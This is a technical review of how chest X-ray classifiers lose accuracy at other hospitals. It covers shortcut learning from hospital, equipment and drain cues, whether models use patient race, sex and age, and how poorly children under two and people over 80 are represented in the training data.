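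Models scored lowest on NIH, with means of 0.74 and 0.76 under ordinary training, compared with 0.87 or more on PadChest and MIMIC-CXR. The images were only 112 pixels wide, and there was no model trained on NIH for comparison, so the low scores could come from NIH's labels as easily as from the change of dataset. In the 2019 grid, models trained on other datasets did worst on CheXpert instead.

### A grid with many scores near chance

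The largest recent experiment found much worse transfer. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven network architectures on each of the four datasets, for six labels, using only PA images. The table shows the median of the seven architectures, with AUROC first and AUPRC second:

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on PadChest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.913 / 0.754 | 0.516 / 0.180 | 0.637 / 0.218 | 0.873 / 0.693 |
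| CheXpert | 0.550 / 0.182 | 0.824 / 0.524 | 0.631 / 0.207 | 0.612 / 0.203 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.499 / 0.157 | 0.510 / 0.167 | 0.873 / 0.667 | 0.700 / 0.252 |
| PadChest | 0.808 / 0.559 | 0.593 / 0.192 | 0.538 / 0.184 | 0.941 / 0.815 |

For every architecture, the AUPRC fell by more than 0.5 when models trained on PadChest were tested on CheXpert or MIMIC-CXR, and by about half as much on NIH. Differences in prevalence can't fully explain this, because the AUROC, which doesn't depend on prevalence, also fell sharply. In three of the datasets, the image counts for the six labels add up exactly to the total number of images, so each image seems to count towards only one label. If so, the average prevalence is one in six, and random guessing would give a mean AUPRC of about 0.167. Many of the external scores are barely above that, and some are below it.

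Other researchers have tested the same pairs and found nothing like this. Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, also trained on MIMIC-CXR and used PA images for their external tests:

| Trained on MIMIC-CXR, mean AUROC | Pooch and colleagues, all frontal views | Moroianu and colleagues, external tests on PA views | Rafferty and Rajan, PA views, median |
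| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tested on MIMIC-CXR | 0.828 | 0.772 | 0.873 |
| Tested on CheXpert | 0.763 | 0.700 | 0.510 |
| Tested on NIH | 0.801 | 0.661 | 0.499 |
| Tested on PadChest | 0.823 | 0.721 | 0.700 |

The restriction to PA images is therefore not enough to explain scores near 0.5.

Label mapping isn't a good explanation either. The loosest match is "lung cancer", for which Rafferty and Rajan also used masses and nodules from NIH and PadChest, but it is only one of six labels. If its score fell to 0.5 while the other five stayed at 0.80, the mean would still be 0.75. The move from MIMIC-CXR to CheXpert is also one of the worst in the grid, even though the two datasets have the same labels from the same labeler and needed no mapping.

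Their method of undersampling probably made the losses look larger by raising the models' scores on their own datasets. They reduced the common classes with one-sided selection, which removes redundant images and those very close to an image of a rarer class. They did this before dividing the data into training and test sets, so the test sets also lost some of their hardest images. This may be why their PadChest models score 0.94 on PadChest, compared with 0.83 in the 2019 grid. Easier test sets should also have helped models trained on other datasets, so undersampling can't easily account for an AUROC of 0.5. But it did leave few examples of some findings. PadChest had just 48 images with pneumothorax across the training, validation and test sets.

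That leaves preprocessing or some other technical fault. The strongest hint is how much the architectures differ on the same pair of datasets. When trained on CheXpert and tested on PadChest, a ResNet101 scored 0.880 and the closely related ResNeXt101 scored 0.543. From MIMIC-CXR to PadChest, the same two scored 0.860 and 0.485. When tested on the dataset they were trained on, they were always within 0.02 of each other. A real difference between the hospitals in Boston and Alicante, or a mistake in preparing the PadChest images, should have affected both architectures in much the same way.

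One possible cause is batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using averages from the training images. These averages may fit poorly when another dataset has different brightness or contrast, and the training batches here held only eight images. Five of the seven architectures normally use batch normalisation. When trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on NIH, those five scored about 0.5, while the other two, both ConvNeXt models, scored 0.71 and 0.74. But the ConvNeXt models did no better than the rest when trained on PadChest, so batch normalisation is at most part of the cause. Each model was trained only once, and repeating the runs with different random seeds would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

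Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the pair of datasets matters more than the architecture. Their results vary too much to support this conclusion well or to serve as an estimate of the usual loss in accuracy.

### Thresholds transfer worse than rankings

Rafferty and Rajan also chose the threshold for each finding that gave the best F1 score on the training dataset, and kept it for the other hospitals. Most of the models then called nearly everything positive. The ResNet50 trained on NIH had a sensitivity of 0.999 on MIMIC-CXR and a specificity (the share of images without the finding that the model calls negative) of 0.001. Its F1 score was 0.286. A model would get the same score (2/7, calculated over all calls together) if every image had exactly one of six labels and the model reported all six each time, because only one call in six would be right.

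A change in disease prevalence alone can't cause this, so the models' scores must have changed. The pattern also appeared both when models were trained on CheXpert and tested on PadChest and when the datasets were swapped.

Chapagai and colleagues also saw large shifts, but often in the opposite direction. With thresholds set on NIH, their DenseNet-121 had a sensitivity for edema of 0.424 on NIH and 0.008 on CheXpert, where it found one of 121 cases. For cardiomegaly, sensitivity fell from 0.409 to 0.136. Both findings still had an AUROC above 0.82, so the model ranked the images fairly well, but the thresholds were poorly suited to CheXpert. A second model, a vision transformer, found no edema cases, yet its sensitivity for atelectasis rose from 0.495 to 0.700. The AUROC fell by only 0.03 to 0.04, so reporting it alone would have hidden these changes in sensitivity.

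### Have newer models narrowed the loss?

The losses reported in 2025 and 2026 aren't consistently smaller than those from 2019. The DenseNet-121 that Moroianu and colleagues trained on MIMIC-CXR scored 0.111 lower on NIH than on MIMIC-CXR, and 0.072 lower on CheXpert. In the 2019 grid, the corresponding losses were 0.028 and 0.066.

The test sets and findings differ too much between these studies to show a trend over time, so comparisons within one study are more informative. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested networks first trained on everyday photographs. Those trained with DINOv3, a recent method from Meta, did best on 512 × 512 pixel X-rays, and they kept this advantage on X-rays from other hospitals. In the tests by Chapagai and colleagues, however, the vision transformer lost 0.041 on CheXpert, slightly more than the 0.033 lost by the older DenseNet.

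The clearest sign of progress comes from a change in training data. Moroianu and colleagues built an image generator from MIMIC-CXR and used it to produce 565,000 artificial X-rays, balanced by sex and race. They trained a DenseNet-121 on these first and then on the same 66,000 real images as before:

| Tested on | Real images only | Artificial images first | Loss from MIMIC-CXR, before | Loss from MIMIC-CXR, after |
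| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.772 | 0.798 | – | – |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.732 | 0.072 | 0.066 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.781 | 0.051 | 0.017 |

All the chest X-rays used to train the generator came from Boston, so the diagnostic model improved on other hospitals' datasets without being trained on their images. The drop in accuracy shrank by two thirds on PadChest but hardly at all on CheXpert.

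Scores on datasets from more distant hospitals are harder to interpret. VinDr-CXR comes from two hospitals in Hanoi, and five radiologists agreed on the labels for its test images. The NIH-trained DenseNet of Chapagai and colleagues had a higher mean AUROC on VinDr-CXR (0.893) than on NIH images (0.829) for the same ten findings, which they attribute to cleaner labels. But the MIMIC-CXR model of Moroianu and colleagues had its worst result on VinDr-CXR, at 0.641, and mixing the artificial images with the real ones did not help there. Cleaner labels alone can't explain both results, and the two studies may have scored different findings.

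The choice of test images can also distort the result. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) compared model results on 305 PadChest images, 80% of which showed scoliosis, with results on a small set of NIH images. The organisers had found the NIH cases by searching reports, and radiologists had then confirmed the labels. The organisers warn that the comparison is not evidence that images from another hospital are easier to read.

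## Do models learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease?

Models can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease if researchers train them on pooled X-rays from a hospital where the disease is common and one where it is rare. Telling the two hospitals apart then helps a model predict the label, but this doesn't help at a third hospital. A model trained on images from a single hospital can't learn to do this, but it can still pick up similar cues, such as which machine took the image.

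### How the shortcut forms

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. In the 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Pooling the two creates a shortcut in three steps:

1. The hospital predicts the label. The odds of pneumonia are 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at NIH, so knowing that an image comes from Mount Sinai instead of NIH raises the odds about 43 times.
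2. The image gives away the hospital, through differences in equipment, image processing or the markers that staff place in the picture.
3. Training rewards the use of this cue. For each image, a network incurs a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. If it gives every image the pooled prevalence of 10.3%, the average penalty is 0.33. If it gives 34.2% to Mount Sinai images and 1.2% to NIH images, the penalty falls to 0.22, a third lower, although it has used no sign of pneumonia.

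Within the pooled data, recognising the hospital improves the predictions, because an ambiguous hazy patch is more likely to have a pneumonia label if it comes from Mount Sinai. At a third hospital, an image's resemblance to Mount Sinai's images doesn't indicate how common pneumonia is there. More images from the same two hospitals would repeat the same association, which is consistent with the remark in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* that adding data doesn't necessarily reduce shortcut learning.

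### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Zech and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 networks on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both combined. They tested them on held-out patients from those hospitals and on 3,807 frontal images from Indiana. The last row of the table shows a rule that ignores the image and gives each patient their hospital's disease prevalence as a score. Its AUC within a single hospital is 0.5 because every patient there gets the same score.

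| AUROC for pneumonia | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Trained on Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Trained on both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| Hospital prevalence only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.861 | – |

The model trained on both hospitals reached an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled test, but within each hospital it did about as well as the model trained there alone. Its advantage came from ranking images from different hospitals against each other. If each image with pneumonia is paired with each image without it, about three quarters of the pairs in the pooled test set mix the two hospitals, and in nearly all of these the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai. The published AUROCs and prevalences imply that the model scored the pneumonia image higher in about 98% of the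 mixed pairs.

Not all of that is a shortcut. By the same calculation, the model trained only on Mount Sinai ordered 89% of the mixed pairs correctly, and the NIH model 79%. Neither was trained on images from both hospitals, so neither could have learned the difference in prevalence between them. Most Mount Sinai images were portable X-rays of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, and many of these images probably did look sicker. The labels differed too, since Mount Sinai's labeling software counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had only raised it as a possibility.

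The pooled model's score of 0.815 in Indiana was the highest of the three models' scores there, so its fall from 0.931 isn't evidence that pooling harmed it. Much of the fall occurred because the pooled score of 0.931 was inflated. However, only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, and the confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885, so the test can't reliably rank the three models.

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital each image came from. It was correct for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. The metal token that technicians use to mark left or right was an especially strong clue, but cropping it out would not have hidden the source. When the team divided 100 NIH images into a 7 × 7 grid, an average of 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

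### Changing the prevalence on purpose

To isolate the effect of prevalence, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the division of those cases between the hospitals changed. The third column of the table gives the calculated score that a model would get if it recognised only the hospital.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUROC from the hospital alone | AUROC, NIH and Mount Sinai | AUROC, Indiana |
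| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the hospitals, the model did about equally well on the internal and external tests. Its internal score rose by 0.07 to 0.16 when one hospital had more pneumonia, regardless of which one. A developer who looked only at the internal test would have picked the model that scored lowest in Indiana.

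The experiment is strong evidence that a difference in prevalence inflates internal scores, but only suggestive evidence that it lowers accuracy elsewhere. In Indiana, all four unbalanced groups scored lower than the balanced one, but the intervals are wide. The lowest score, 0.641, has an interval of 0.552 to 0.730, which overlaps the balanced group's interval of 0.645 to 0.819.

### COVID-19, where the source gave away the answer

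In early 2020, few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were available, and several teams combined them with older images of other patients. All the positive images came from one source and all the negative ones from another. A model can separate the two classes perfectly without learning anything about the disease, so Joseph Janizek called this problem "worst-case confounding" in a 2021 article by the University of Washington's Allen School.

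In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt this set-up. Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 images, mostly from figures in scientific papers, with the 112,120 images of ChestX-ray14. For the second, they tried to choose more similar sources, combining 1,596 COVID-19 images from hospitals in the Valencia region with 96,270 negative images from PadChest, which comes from the same region.

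DeGrave and colleagues found that their models had AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on held-out images from the training sources, but 0.70 and 0.76 when each was tested on the other dataset. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the models lost about half of their advantage over guessing, or slightly more. Drawing both classes from the same region didn't prevent the loss.

The team checked other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks showed the same gap, so model size wasn't the cause. The definition of a positive case also differed, since the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests and some of those patients may have had clear lungs. But the gap persisted when the team counted only images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

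They then edited images to see which cues mattered. When they swapped the left-or-right markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive images, and the probability rose from about 1 in 76,000 to just under 1%. Both changes were larger than nearly all those from moving 1,000 random patches of the same size. These are single examples, but they are direct evidence that the model's output depended on the edited cues, and more convincing than a map of "important" pixels.

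DeGrave and colleagues also warn that an external test can miss some shortcuts. Networks that recognised a patient's sex or the X-ray view at one set of hospitals could still do so at another. If COVID-19 were more common in men at both, a model could use sex to improve its accuracy on both the internal and external tests. The team concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of disease. This slightly overstates their evidence, because they showed that such cues were available in the external images but did not measure how much of the external score depended on them.

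Training methods that make models ignore differences between hospitals can't work here because each class comes from its own source, so removing information about the source also removes information about the label. It is better to collect both classes in the same way. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four COVID-19 collections with networks that were each built to detect one kind of cue. In COVIDx, an early collection assembled by computer scientists, differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the label. The other three collections, curated by medical professionals, had neither problem, but networks built to detect sharpness and contrast would miss a marker on the image that revealed the label.

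### Can a network tell the four datasets apart?

Rafferty and Rajan trained a DenseNet-161 to identify which of the four main datasets a PA image came from. It was correct for essentially all images from MIMIC-CXR, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest, and for 89.7% of those from CheXpert. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. They used only PA images, so the large differences in the proportion of AP views between the datasets can't explain this result.

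The published table is inconsistent. Its specificity of 0.973 for CheXpert means that the network assigned 2.7% of the other datasets' images to CheXpert, which isn't possible if it assigned almost every one of those images to its true source. The error is too small to affect the conclusion that the datasets are easy to tell apart.

Rafferty and Rajan suggest that the network recognised the datasets by their scanners, image processing or printed text, but they left the text in the images and didn't test these causes separately. Their result shows that a network can tell these datasets apart, but they didn't test whether models trained to detect disease use this information. Knowing the dataset helps a model predict a finding when the finding's prevalence differs between the combined datasets. For example, effusion has a prevalence of 40% in CheXpert and 8% in PadChest. If researchers pooled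 equal numbers of images from each, a model that recognised only the dataset would have an AUROC of about 0.72 for effusion.

Learning to tell datasets apart can't explain the drop in performance of most models in the grids of external tests, because those models trained on only one dataset. Different labels, unfamiliar images or shortcuts learned within the training hospital are more plausible causes.

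### Shortcuts inside a single hospital

A model can also learn to recognise which department of a hospital took an X-ray. Zech and colleagues trained a network to separate portable X-rays from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and its emergency department, and it made no mistakes on 6,254 test images. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, and the hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

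Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8%. But the department is nearly useless for predicting pneumonia, even though it is easy to recognise. Knowing it changes the odds of pneumonia by a factor of only 1.4, and more than nine in ten of these images came from the wards, so a model that relied on the department alone would have an AUROC of about 0.51.

View could be a stronger cue, because sicker patients more often have portable AP images. A model could learn to give any such image a higher probability of pneumonia. As with age, this would raise its AUROC on a mixed group of patients without helping a doctor decide which of two bedridden patients has pneumonia.

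A network may also learn to recognise chest drains instead of the disease they treat. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a tube to let the air out, and many NIH images labelled as pneumothorax show such a tube. The tube may be easier to detect than the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung. A network that relied on it would do well on patients already diagnosed and treated, but miss new cases in the emergency department. Testing at another hospital might not reveal this, since doctors there use drains too. Zech and colleagues raise both the portable X-rays and the drains as possibilities, but measured neither effect.

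### Race, sex and age

Networks can also recognise characteristics of the patient. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks can predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays and other scans with high accuracy. According to Glocker and colleagues, who used the same patient samples, expert radiologists can't do this, or at least aren't trained to, and nobody has yet identified which image features make it possible.

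More recently, Kim and colleagues trained simple linear models to predict patients' sex, race and age from the features of six existing networks, using MIMIC-CXR. The average AUROC was 0.94 for sex and 0.83 (range 0.71 to 0.90) for distinguishing Black from White patients. The features explained about 56% of the variation in age. Five of the six networks had not been trained specifically on chest X-rays.

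It can be hard to say whether a model's use of age counts as a shortcut. In the Allen School article, Alex DeGrave gives the example of a model that predicts a higher chance of COVID-19 because a patient appears elderly. The association may be real, but a doctor who already knows the patient's age would unknowingly count it twice when using the model's prediction.

### Recognising a characteristic is different from using it

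Gichoya and colleagues also took a network trained to detect disease, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict race from its features. The new layer could predict race even when race and disease were only weakly correlated. They concluded that disease models risk using race in their predictions.

Glocker and colleagues argue that this test can't prove that a model uses race to predict disease. A network's final layer gives each image feature a weight for each task. Suppose a network has two features, *a* and *b*, and predicts disease from *a* + *b*, while race depends on *a* − *b*. A new final layer could predict race perfectly, but if the sum and the difference are unrelated, race plays no part in the disease prediction. The test can still rule out the use of race, because the final layer couldn't use race if it were impossible to predict from the features.

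They demonstrated the problem by running the same test on networks that couldn't have learned race as a shortcut to disease. These are the AUROCs for predicting race on CheXpert:

| Frozen network | White | Asian | Black |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained to detect disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
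| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Features from a network trained on disease labels predicted race no better than features from a network trained on photographs. A network that Glocker and colleagues trained to predict disease, sex and race together scored about 0.17 higher on race. If the disease-only model had learned to recognise race as a step towards diagnosis, its features would probably have come closer to that score. Adding sex and race as training tasks barely changed the accuracy for disease.

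They tested more directly whether the disease model uses age, sex or race by examining the main directions in which its features varied. Age lined up with the direction that separated healthy from diseased patients, while sex and race showed no visible pattern. Statistical tests still showed a small difference between Black patients and others in the model's scores for effusion, so they describe their result as a lack of strong evidence that the model uses race.

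Kim and colleagues measured use in another way. They removed the part of a network's features that a linear model could use to predict a characteristic, retrained the disease classifier on what was left, and recorded the drop in AUROC. They did this for 24 patient characteristics and 10 findings:

| Characteristic | AUROC for predicting it from the features | Mean drop in AUROC for findings after removal |
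| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest characteristic to recognise but among the least useful for predicting findings. Heart failure was harder to recognise, but removing it lowered accuracy the most, while removing age lowered it by 0.012. The strength of the association between a characteristic and a finding explained about half of the variation in these drops. This fits the shortcut mechanism, since a network gains little in training from a cue that barely predicts the label. Race and age had about the same average strength of association with the findings, but removing age lowered accuracy eight times as much as removing race. Kim and colleagues attribute this to race being associated with only a few findings, largely through other illnesses.

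The drop for heart failure doesn't have to mean that the model used a shortcut either. Heart failure causes edema and effusions and often enlarges the heart, so the procedure probably removed some real signs of disease.

The small drop for race is good evidence about simple classifiers on frozen features, but weaker evidence about other models. After the removal, a more flexible network could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91, so most of the information remained in a form that a linear classifier couldn't use. When the team used a nonlinear method to remove five of the characteristics, sex and race again mattered least, at about a fifth of the effect of heart failure. Developers commonly fine-tune the whole network on the disease labels, which could let it use these characteristics in ways this experiment didn't test.

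## Does under-representing a group in training make a model worse for that group?

Under-representing a group can make a model worse for that group, but for men and women the effect seems to be small unless one sex is almost missing from the training data. Women appear in about 41% to 50% of the images in the four datasets. At those shares, the drop in performance for women is roughly estimated at less than 0.01 on a scale similar to the AUROC. However, models trained on adults make far more mistakes on children under about two, whose chests look different and who are nearly absent from these datasets.

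The best evidence on men and women comes from experiments that varied the proportion of each sex in the training images while keeping the total number of images fixed. Comparing a finished model's errors on women and men can't show whether under-representation caused the difference, because women and men in a dataset also differ in age, illness and treatment.

### Training on one sex

*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) used DenseNet-121 networks trained to detect the 14 NIH findings. Women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training data, and the study tested every model on men and women separately. The male and female sets contained equal numbers of images with each finding, so a difference in prevalence couldn't explain the results. The study repeated the experiment on 20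 random splits of the data, each with 48,568 images. The results held with two other architectures, ResNet and Inception-v3, and on CheXpert.

Models trained only on men did worse on women than models trained only on women, and vice versa. When one sex made up 25% of the training set, its average AUROC over all findings was still significantly lower than with a balanced set. But models trained on a balanced set did no measurably worse on either sex than models trained only on that sex, so most of what a network learns from one sex seems to carry over to the other.

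The study is better evidence that a loss exists than of its size. Larrazabal and colleagues present the AUROCs for individual findings as box plots, and show two findings, pneumothorax and atelectasis, at every ratio. They emphasize statistical significance, but the 20 splits reuse the same images, so their results aren't independent, and even a very small difference can look highly significant.

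### Breast tissue, repeated patients and label errors

Some models did worse on women even when trained only on women. One proposed reason is that breast tissue casts a shadow over the lower lungs. According to the review *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024), this shadow can also hide disease from radiologists or look like disease to them.

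Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, tested this idea on NIH and CheXpert. Some NIH patients have up to 184 images, so a few people can dominate a training set. The team therefore used one image per patient, choosing one with the finding if there was one. They trained ResNet50 networks on sets that were 0%, 50% or 100% women, over ten splits, and tested them on equal numbers of men and women.

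The ratio of men to women in the training data affected the results, strongly for some findings. But it wasn't the only cause of the gap between the sexes, because for most findings the models didn't do better on whichever sex was in the majority. Pneumothorax models, for example, did better on men in NIH and on women in CheXpert, whatever the ratio.

A physical difference between the sexes should not reverse from one hospital to another. Weng and colleagues also cropped out the lower two fifths of every image, which removed the breasts. Accuracy fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. When they trained pneumothorax models on one dataset and tested them on the other, a large gap appeared only on NIH test images, whichever dataset the model was trained on. This suggests that the gap comes from the NIH patients or labels, which makes breast tissue an unlikely main cause.

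Chest drains may partly explain the gap in model performance between men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that models in both datasets were more likely to miss a pneumothorax in patients without a drain. If one sex more often had a drain at the time of the X-ray, a gap would appear even with equal numbers of men and women in the training data.

Choosing images with a finding, rather than at random, also raised the AUROC. Weng and colleagues took this as evidence that many "No Finding" labels are wrong, especially in NIH. That is plausible, but their rule also makes the test easier, so scores would rise somewhat even if every label were right. Anyone who ever had the finding counts as a positive case, which leaves only patients who never had it as negatives, and these patients are probably healthier.

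### Experiments that found little or no effect

Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues (2022) studied COVID-19 screening in *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches*. They used one image from each of 700 COVID-19 patients and varied the share of men from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Another 700 images, which showed normal chests, other pneumonias or both depending on the task, were always half male and half female. Mean accuracy stayed between 97.0% and 98.9% in all 33 combinations of sex ratio and task, with no clear trend.

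This is weak evidence that sex doesn't matter. All of the COVID-19 images came from one hospital group, HM Hospitales, and all of the others from NIH. As with the early COVID-19 models that DeGrave and colleagues analysed, a network could reach high accuracy by recognising the source, which works equally well for men and women. The main tables also give only one accuracy for both sexes combined at each ratio, so a loss confined to the missing sex would look smaller than it was.

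In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran a more informative test on several models, including some that detect effusion in MIMIC-CXR. They first trained a model on a random sample of the dataset, then fine-tuned copies on sets in which a group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. Fine-tuning without any older patients did not change accuracy for older patients. But in a dataset of skin images, accuracy on images from one source was almost 10% lower when the fine-tuning set had none from that source.

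However, the first round of training had already included every group. The result for age therefore shows that the mix of ages in the fine-tuning data may not matter, but not how a model would do if it were trained without any older patients.

### When the mix should matter

A simple way to think about this is to ask how much an image of a man teaches a model about women. Suppose it is worth a fraction *k* of an image of a woman. The useful amount of training data for women is then:

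useful images = images of women + *k* × images of men

Here is the result for a training set of 100,000 images:

| Share of women | *k* = 1 (men and women look alike) | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 0 (nothing carries over) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 100,000 | 75,000 | 50,000 |
| 41% | 100,000 | 70,500 | 41,000 |
| 0% | 100,000 | 50,000 | 0 |

If *k* is 0.5, reducing the share of women from 50% to 41% removes only 6% of the useful data, while reducing it to 0% removes a third. Losing 6% hardly matters in a dataset of this size, but it could matter for a rare finding with a hundred examples. The value of *k* probably differs between findings, and should be lowest where the finding, or the healthy chest around it, looks different in the two groups. A small network may also lack the capacity to learn a separate pattern for each group, and would then favour the larger one.

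Alloula and colleagues propose a way to check this before collecting more data. They measure how far apart two groups lie in the pretrained model's features, separately for images with and without the finding. Their measure, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the groups in the share of images that falls in any one region of the feature space. A classifier that uses these features labels every image in some region positive, so its sensitivity is the share of images with the finding that fall in that region. If the distance for those images is 0.02, sensitivity can't differ between the groups by more than two percentage points, whatever mix of images the classifier was trained on.

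A large distance between two groups doesn't necessarily mean that the training mix matters, because the groups can differ in ways unrelated to the disease. Kim and colleagues showed that sex is easy to predict from a network's features, so the distance between the sexes is too large to guarantee anything about the effect of the mix. Still, Alloula and colleagues found that the mix mattered more for groups that lay further apart across their four datasets.

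### Children

A child's chest differs from an adult's in ways that change the correct diagnosis. The heart takes up more of a child's chest, so a heart that spans 55% of the chest's width can be normal in a newborn but enlarged in an adult. Babies also have a large thymus, a gland in front of the heart that can look like disease on an X-ray.

In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025) trained cardiomegaly models on NIH, CheXpert, PadChest and the adult dataset VinDr-CXR. They set each model's threshold on its own dataset, then tested the model on healthy Vietnamese children aged 10 or under. All four models wrongly reported an enlarged heart more often in younger children (correlation −0.93). Among healthy adults, the error rate showed no consistent trend with age. In a blog post of the same title, Lu, Hua and Erdman reported error rates of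 up to 50% for ages 0 to 1. Matching the contrast of the children's images to that of the adults' didn't solve the problem, which supports anatomy as the cause.

Under-representation of children is hard to fix because public imaging data on them is scarce. *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (Cincinnati Children's, 2026) reports that the published version of a study found that children accounted for 6,026 of the 512,608 cases with a known age in public medical imaging datasets, or just over 1%.

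Newer models have the same weakness. Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026), in *From Adults to Children*, adapted six foundation models (large networks pretrained for general use) and two older networks to the adult dataset VinDr-CXR, then tested them on a Vietnamese dataset of children. The mean AUROC over five labels fell from about 0.92 to about 0.78, and every model lost more than 0.10. The two datasets were also labeled differently. One radiologist labeled each child's image, while three labeled each adult training image, and a finding counted if any of them reported it. Models can lose up to 0.13 even between datasets of adults, so part of this drop may not be due to age.

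Comparing training sets isolates the effect of age better. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies, including a 2023 experiment by Rajaraman on outlining the lungs in chest X-rays. The experiment scored each outline by its overlap with the correct one, where 1 is perfect. For children under two, a network trained on children scored 0.93, and versions trained with adult data scored 0.64 to 0.88. For the two older age groups, training on adults worked just as well. Outlining lungs is easier than diagnosis, but the experiment suggests that models need children's images mainly for patients under two.

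A test of a commercial product gave a similar result. Shin, Son and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, ran Lunit's chest X-ray software on 2,273 images of patients aged 18 or under at a Korean hospital. Excluding cardiomegaly, the software's accuracy was about 75% for children aged two or under and 96.9% for older children, close to the 97% to 99% that the company reports for adults.

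Some of that difference reflects illness, since about 28% of the youngest children's images in the study showed a finding, compared with 9% of the others. The radiologist who set the correct answers had also seen the software's output, which probably made the software look more accurate than it was at every age.

*Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, 2025) tested the same product on 958 children in Freiburg. The product's AUROC was 0.91 at ages 2 to 6 and 0.96 at ages 7 to 14. Raising the threshold from 15, the adult setting, to 44.5 cut the false positive rate from 17.7% to 7.6%, but also lowered sensitivity from 87.5% to 80%. A later study by Shin, which Laborie and colleagues also cover, instead lowered the thresholds for three findings. For pneumothorax in children aged two or under, this raised sensitivity only from 0.5 to 0.6. Changing the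 threshold can help with older children, but it doesn't replace training on images of infants.

### People over 80

There is much less evidence for the very old. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues trained COVID-19 models on one age band at a time and tested them on the others. Accuracy fell as the age gap between training and test patients grew, and the drop was largest in the older groups. Even so, accuracy stayed above 90% in most cases.

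The number of images also differed between the age bands. For separating COVID-19 from normal chests, the team had 1,496 images per class for people in their sixties but only 105 for those aged 80 or over. The models trained on these two bands were 98.8% and 94.3% accurate, respectively, on patients from the same band. The shortage of images in the older band could explain that difference without any effect of age.

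Researchers could test the effect of under-representation directly with public data, because CheXpert has plenty of images of people aged 80 or over. They could replace some images of younger adults in a training set with the same number of these images, then check whether the model makes fewer errors on older patients not used in training.

### The effect at 41% women

None of these experiments tested a share of exactly 41%, but Meissen and colleagues' study allows an estimate. They trained anomaly detectors, which learn only from normal images and flag anything unusual, on NIH, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. A group's score rose in a straight line with its share of the training images. Meissen and colleagues found that going from 0% to 100% raised the score by 0.089 for women and 0.050 for men. For women, that gives these losses compared with a balanced training set:

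| Training set | Share of women | Estimated loss for women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No women | 0% | 0.045 |
| One quarter women | 25% | 0.022 |
| CheXpert | 40.6% | 0.008 |
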